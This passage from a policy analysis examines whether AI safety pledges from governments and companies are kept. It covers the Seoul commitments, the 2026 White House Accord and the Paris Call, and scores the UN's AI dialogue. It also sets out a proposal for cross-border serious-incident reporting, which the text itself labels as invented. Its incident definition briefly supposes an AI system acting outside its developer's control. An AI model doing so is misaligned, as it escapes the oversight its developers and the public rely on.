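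Governments did worst on thresholds. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop proposals by the Paris summit on what level of risk would be unacceptable. This promise was more demanding than opening an institute, because a real threshold could require a government to stop one of its own companies from releasing a product. The Paris summit produced no shared threshold, and companies still decide for themselves what risk is intolerable. Governments followed through on research but largely failed to keep pledges that would have required them to constrain companies, much as the enforcement view predicts.

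### The White House Accord: dated steps

Two agreements from late 2026 allow a more direct comparison of pledges with and without dates. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later White House statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

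The Accord is voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes it as "morally binding". It provides for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

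The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to five dated steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last two columns of the table are judgements about how a company could carry out the steps.

| Deadline | Step | Cheapest way to comply | Better evidence of a real change |
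|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team | New staff with the power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a narrow review | Access to unreleased models and published findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a general plan | Dated steps that outsiders can check |
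| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Write down current practice | A standard that some current practices fail |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Schedule a meeting and postpone it | A public summary of the problems the committee found |

The first step requires little change, since companies that already publish safety frameworks presumably have staff who monitor model safety. Hiring an auditor could change much more, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive the report in 2028 and still have met its own deadline.

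The wording also varies in strength. The companies "committed" to having minimum standards in place but only "will aim to" hold the board review, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If a board committee doesn't meet by the end of January, the company can still truthfully say that it tried to hold the review.

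The administration can pressure the signatories. When the task force started work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government is also a large customer. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The administration hasn't threatened the same penalty for breaking the Accord, but the companies know that it could. Congress could also turn the Accord into law, which gives the companies another reason to show that the voluntary version works.

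### The Paris Call: broad promises without dates

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. It covers areas where the Seoul pledges fell short, such as a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut the models down, including during training. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

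Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives no dates for these promises and weakens several of them. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows some outside testing can carry on as before. The signatories only see value in stronger reporting of serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is firmer, but the text doesn't require companies to demonstrate them to anyone.

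Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. Its signatories set no shared risk limits, although governments meeting in Seoul had said two and a half years earlier that they would work on them. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

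The exact text and the list of signatories vary between official websites. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, has nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the Call remains open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not Sakana AI's absence.

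The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also have the signatories calling for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version doesn't include verification in that sentence. An evaluator would have to establish which text the signatories had accepted before judging them on verification.

### Comparing the two

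Some companies signed both agreements and some signed only one, which allows a rough comparison. Amazon signed neither, although it had joined the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

| | Signed the Paris Call | Didn't sign the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed the White House Accord** | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX |
| **Didn't sign the Accord** | Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and others | Amazon |

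Both agreements deal with outside scrutiny of AI models, so in February 2027 an evaluator could ask every company in the table whether it has hired an external safety auditor since September 2026, what the auditor can examine, and whether the findings will be public. If the Accord's deadline matters, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX should have made more new audit arrangements than Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. If both groups had done about the same, the deadline would look less important than the general pressure on the industry.

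The comparison would still be weak evidence about the effect of dates alone. The groups are tiny, and the Accord also has a powerful government's backing, while France has much less influence over American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may do more than the others because they worked with outside testers before signing anything, so the evaluator should compare each company's new contracts with those it had in September 2026.

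G20 promises with dates have lower compliance scores, and the same may be true of dated promises in the Accord. If Google hired its auditor on 20 January 2027, it would have missed its deadline by three weeks, while Microsoft could hire nobody and still say that it supports outside evaluation where appropriate.

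## Designing follow-up for the UN dialogue on AI and the AI summits

No government has promised anything at the UN AI Dialogue yet, so its organisers can still decide in advance how to check promises. Their next chance is the New York meeting in May 2027, four months before the review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The mandate and the first session

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), describes the Dialogue as a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It lists seven subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Each meeting includes a presentation by the scientific panel, a plenary for governments and other groups, a segment for senior officials and thematic discussions. The meetings alternate between Geneva and New York,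 and each is held alongside an existing UN event.

The Geneva session in July 2026 drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to figures CADE reported when the co-chairs published their summary. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts the total above 4,200, perhaps because it includes people who registered but did not attend.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the session, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

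- AI could help development but also has wide social and economic effects, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

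None of the four specifies who should act, how much they should spend or when, so no government could break them. Resolution 79/325 also requires little of governments. It encourages UN agencies to take the discussions into account and donors to contribute. Its strictest requirement is that scientists nominated to the scientific panel disclose conflicts of interest.

The 2027 co-chairs have to turn these areas into "common understandings" that governments accept. That will be difficult. The first co-chairs, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

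### The Scientific Panel

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They review existing research, and their yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish shorter briefs and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

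The Panel can therefore tell governments how often a type of failure occurs, but it can't recommend a law or judge whether a government has kept a promise. It could still help with follow-up by defining terms and estimating baselines. For example, if it published a definition of a serious AI incident, governments could use it in a pledge instead of negotiating their own definition.

Some governments already distrust the Panel. The General Assembly had created it by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence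 and handling disagreements. That would be wise, because a government that dislikes a finding will first look for faults in the procedure.

### A scorecard for the Dialogue

The table shows the Dialogue's scores on the six features that forum designers can vary. A score of 0 means the feature is absent, 1 means it is weak or optional, and 2 means there is a firm arrangement for it.

| Feature | Mark | Supporting text |
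|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0 | The areas of convergence are observations. Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", but the text doesn't say by whom. |
| Indicators | 0 | Resolution 79/325 sets no measurements of progress. |
| Reporting duties | 1 | The Assembly encourages UN agencies to report on "progress and challenges" in capacity-building. It asks governments for no reports. |
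| Peer review | 0 | Governments "share best practices", with no procedure for assessing anyone's record. |
| Funding | 1 | The secretariat works "within existing resources and mandates", and donors may make voluntary contributions. |
| Outside consequences | 0 | Governments face none. |

The Dialogue scores 2 out of 12 in total. Governments created it for discussion, so the low score doesn't mean it has failed. The IGF would score about as low, and governments have just made it permanent. The Dialogue's future is less secure, because the General Assembly may decide during the Compact review whether to continue it and the Panel. The co-chairs therefore have a reason to show some practical result by September 2027.

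### What the main groups of governments want

The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, often speaks at the UN together with China. In its Geneva statement, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing and a Dialogue that leads to practical cooperation. It would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. An evaluator could measure this access, although the Group set no numerical targets. The Group also insisted on respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", so many of its members would probably oppose a compulsory report.

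The European Union is more concerned with evidence. Its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) complains that governments make decisions based on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure", and asks for a Panel free of outside influence. It also mentions the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". But it defines success as clarity about AI's opportunities and challenges and a willingness to keep working together, which is a weak test because governments could almost pass it by agreeing to meet again.

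The United States objects to the UN's Panel and Dialogue, which its representative called a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" before the vote in February. At the New Delhi summit the same month, Brookings reports, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Yet the United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7. It may object mainly to a UN role, or it may be willing to sign any text that requires little. Seeing whether it would sign a more demanding text outside the UN would help to show which explanation is right.

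Governments also disagree about human rights. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to them in the joint statement of the G77 and China, or in those of Japan and Turkey. Uruguay read out the G77 statement but endorsed human rights law in its own. The analysis suggests that access to AI is the theme most likely to lead to commitments. That is probably right about what governments will sign, but access is expensive, and earlier UN funds for digital development received little money.

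### Four options for New York

| Option | What it needs | Who would probably resist | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | The co-chairs' time, plus the consultations they already have to hold | Few governments, though the G77 wants more implementation | The 2027 text repeats the four areas from 2026 |
| Voluntary national pledges | A template for who will do what, by when and with what money, and a public list | Governments with nothing to announce, and finance ministries | The pledges describe programmes that were already in the budget |
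| Common reporting form | A few fixed questions, and staff who read the answers and ask about gaps | Small ministries, and governments that opposed the UN's cyber survey | Few replies, or the same blanks two years in a row |
| Peer review by a willing group | An agreed procedure, travel money, and a rule that the reviewed government can't block the report | Governments that see it as a club judging outsiders | Reviewers offer only praise, or the members all come from one region |

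A summary is the easiest and most likely choice, since any text that goes further needs the agreement of governments that disagree about what the forum is for. At a meeting the Global Network Initiative held in Geneva, participants complained that AI forums don't explain how outside contributions shape the results. The co-chairs could at least address this complaint, with little work, by publishing a list of the proposals they received and a sentence on why they used or rejected each.

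Pledges would be popular with ministers, who like having something to announce. Governments would have to submit them in writing, because three-minute announcements from 163 delegations would take more than eight hours of a two-day meeting. The greater danger is that ministries would relabel existing work as new pledges, so the pledge template should include a field for what the government had already planned to spend.

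A reporting form would be more useful, but only if someone reads the answers. Reading answers from 163 governments would take a fairly large staff, which the UN is unlikely to pay for. A group of 15 or 20 willing governments could run both the form and a short peer review with a handful of people. Resolution 79/325 doesn't authorise such a group, but governments can answer questions voluntarily without authorisation.

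The best plan is probably for the co-chairs to seek short common understandings among all governments while a willing group announces a form and peer review for one subject. The group could then show its first results to the Compact review in September. A trial on one subject would be easier to abandon if it failed.

### What is different about AI safety

A handful of developers hold most of the relevant facts about severe risks from advanced AI models. Governments can count their own schools, but even a ministry that reports honestly on failures inside AI companies can pass on only what those companies have told it.

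Companies also have reasons for secrecy besides embarrassment. A full account of how a model helped someone break into a network could help the next attacker. With ozone, outsiders could get around secrecy by detecting banned chemicals in the air. They have no similar way to detect an AI failure that a company notices on its own servers and quickly fixes.

Confidential spot checks would help. Suppose a company logs 100 safety events and wrongly fails to report ten of them. An auditor who reads 20 entries at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The public would see only the auditor's conclusion. This works only if employees log the events, so companies would also need protected channels for whistleblowers.

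Yearly meetings are too slow for AI. The EU statement mentions capabilities that were unimaginable "only a few months or even weeks ago". If a serious failure happened the week after the New York meeting, ministers wouldn't discuss it at the Dialogue for about a year. The Panel's briefs can shorten the delay, but warnings have to go out between meetings. Technical definitions will also need revision more often than the pledge.

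Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Governments therefore cannot yet verify a pledge to make AI "safe". They can verify whether a company ran a test or reported a failure, so a forum should ask for those actions first.

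### One commitment in full: reporting serious AI incidents

Reporting serious incidents to other countries is a good subject for a trial. The EU wants information shared faster, and developing countries use models built by companies in other countries, so both would benefit from warnings. At the Geneva session, the co-chair of one discussion asked for compatible incident reporting before the 2027 meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The commitment below and its costs are invented.

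| Element | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Text | "From 1 July 2027, each of us will notify the others of any serious AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it." |
| Responsible body | One named office in each country, such as its AI institute or cyber agency, and a small international desk |
| Baseline | Incidents from July to December 2026, and how many of them governments reported to each other |
| Indicator | The share of incidents found by outsiders that governments had already notified |
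| Report date | 31 March each year, beginning in 2028 |
| Reviewer | Two participating governments, picked by lot, and an independent engineer |
| Cost | About $2 million a year for the desk |
| Consequence | A public list of late notices, and a temporary loss of access to other members' detailed reports |

The Royal Society has pointed out that it is unclear what counts as an "AI-specific" incident, because AI can also worsen harms that have other causes. The Straits Times reports that hackers attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there were signs they had used AI. Governments could treat the attack as a cyber incident, an AI incident or both. A workable definition would cover any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes a death, disrupts an essential service, or acts outside its developer's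 control. For an attack that people carried out with AI, the test could be whether other governments need to know about the model to protect themselves.

**Responsible body.** The national office needs a duty officer and the authority to send notices without waiting for a minister. The international desk would forward notices, keep the records and run occasional tests like those for the UN's cyber contacts. The OECD could host the desk because it already works on monitoring and reporting AI incidents. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, describes a closed discussion in Athens held to build on that work and clarify which institutions governments need. Developing countries might prefer a UN host, but the Dialogue's future is uncertain until the Compact review.

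Some notification would happen without this pledge. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The pledge would add the step of telling other governments. An evaluator should count only that step as follow-through, and should check how often it already happened in late 2026. A company could use all 15 days and the government another three, so foreign ministries might get the warning 18 days after the company discovered the problem.

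**Indicator.** The number of notices is a bad measure because it rises both when governments become more open and when AI causes more trouble. A better measure would compare the notices with a list that journalists and researchers compile independently. If they find 24 incidents in six months and governments had already given notice of 12 of them, the score is 50%. If governments sent 30 notices in all, and these also represent about half of all incidents, the true total is about 60, and about 18 incidents are missing from both lists.

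The estimate assumes that an incident's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. But a dramatic failure is likely to be on both, so the number of incidents on neither list is probably higher than estimated. Governments could also wait for a newspaper story and then send a notice, so only notices sent before the outside report should count.

**Report date and reviewer.** Publishing the report on 31 March would give delegates about a month to read it if the Dialogue keeps meeting in May. The reviewers would ask each government about late notices and about incidents that only outsiders found. The World Health Organization can take reports of a disease outbreak from unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. The AI desk could do the same for AI incidents and publish whether the government replied.

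Six staff for the desk at $200,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year. A secure messaging system might add $500,000, and two exercises $300,000. Twenty governments could split the $2 million total at $100,000 each. That is a small amount for a government, but the total is more than the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund received in 2025, so the members should sign funding agreements before the desk opens.

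A government that repeatedly sends notices late would stop receiving the detailed technical reports for six months. It would still get urgent warnings, because its citizens shouldn't be put at risk by their government's failure. To give companies a reason to cooperate too, governments could put a 48-hour reporting clause in their contracts for AI services, although a developer with few government customers could ignore it.

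Punishing every failure could make companies hide more of them. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for accidental violations when pilots promptly report them to a confidential safety scheme. AI regulators could give companies that promptly report failures similar protection from fines, while leaving victims free to sue.

The pledge would be weakest if the United States and China stayed out, because most of the leading developers are based there. Other governments could still share what they learned from victims in their territory, but they would usually know less and find out later.

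### A universal forum or a small group

The main argument for including every country is legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the UN as the only platform through which every country can help shape global governance. A country with no AI industry can still suffer when a foreign model fails in its hospitals. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues that a "handful of large economies" can't decide AI governance alone.

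But including every country also makes agreement harder. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that the UN may struggle to agree on more than the least that all members will accept. Small groups can meet more often, and their members have more to lose from disappointing each other. They can also bring in the companies that have the relevant information. According to Tanner and colleagues, G7 leaders discussed incident sharing and met AI executives at Évian in June 2026, and France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the talks.

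Governments could use both a small group and a universal forum for incident reporting, because a small group is better for exchanging sensitive details and a universal forum is better for deciding who should receive warnings. About 20 governments and the leading developers would share technical reports, while every country with a working contact point would get urgent warnings. The group would present its yearly figures to the Dialogue, where other governments could question its members.

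Developing countries might reasonably object that this makes them second-class members. The group could respond by publishing its entry conditions, admitting any government that meets them, and funding poorer governments' efforts to do so. If it has admitted no new members after three years, the objection will have proved right.

The AI summits are small enough for this work but lack continuity because each host sets a new theme. Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds lapsed around that time, and no official was responsible for following up on it.

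Future hosts could fix part of this without a permanent secretariat. The outgoing host would publish every pledge with its deadline and the office responsible. The next host would open its meeting by reporting what had happened to each pledge, including those it disliked. An independent institute should keep a copy of the list in case a host drops it.

### The Manchester Compact and the Secretary-General's deadline

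Two proposals from late November 2026 could accommodate this kind of follow-up. On 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

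The G20 is a sensible size for this and includes the United States, China and the EU as well as large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. As president, Britain can also arrange ministerial meetings before and after the leaders' summit. In the G20 data, compliance is higher when such meetings take place.

The main principle, that humans must stay in control, would be hard to test because every government could agree to it and then claim that humans already are. The provisions on disclosure and independent checks are more promising because an outsider can see whether they are followed. If American opposition forces Britain to choose, Britain should give up some of the grand language about control to keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

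A week earlier, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres had called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's text urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

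Over the following day, Guterres said the starting point could be agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the Security Council on 24 November, he said governments should use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on common baselines for advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. He also wanted accountability to extend to companies, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

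His call has a deadline, but no government has accepted it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that he is about to leave office after ten years. His successor will have to decide whether to continue the call.

Governments have little time, but they could settle the basic requirements in New York in May, approve them at the Compact review in September and have a framework by late November 2027. A full framework with independent oversight is very unlikely by then, given the American position. A shared definition of a serious incident, a list of contact points and a first trial of the reporting system would be realistic.

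If the G20 and the UN both adopt incident reporting in 2027, each will probably claim the credit. Records from the negotiations would help an evaluator separate their effects, especially drafts that show when the 72-hour deadline first appeared and who proposed it. The organisers should also agree on a single reporting form before then, or the same few officials will have to report every incident twice.
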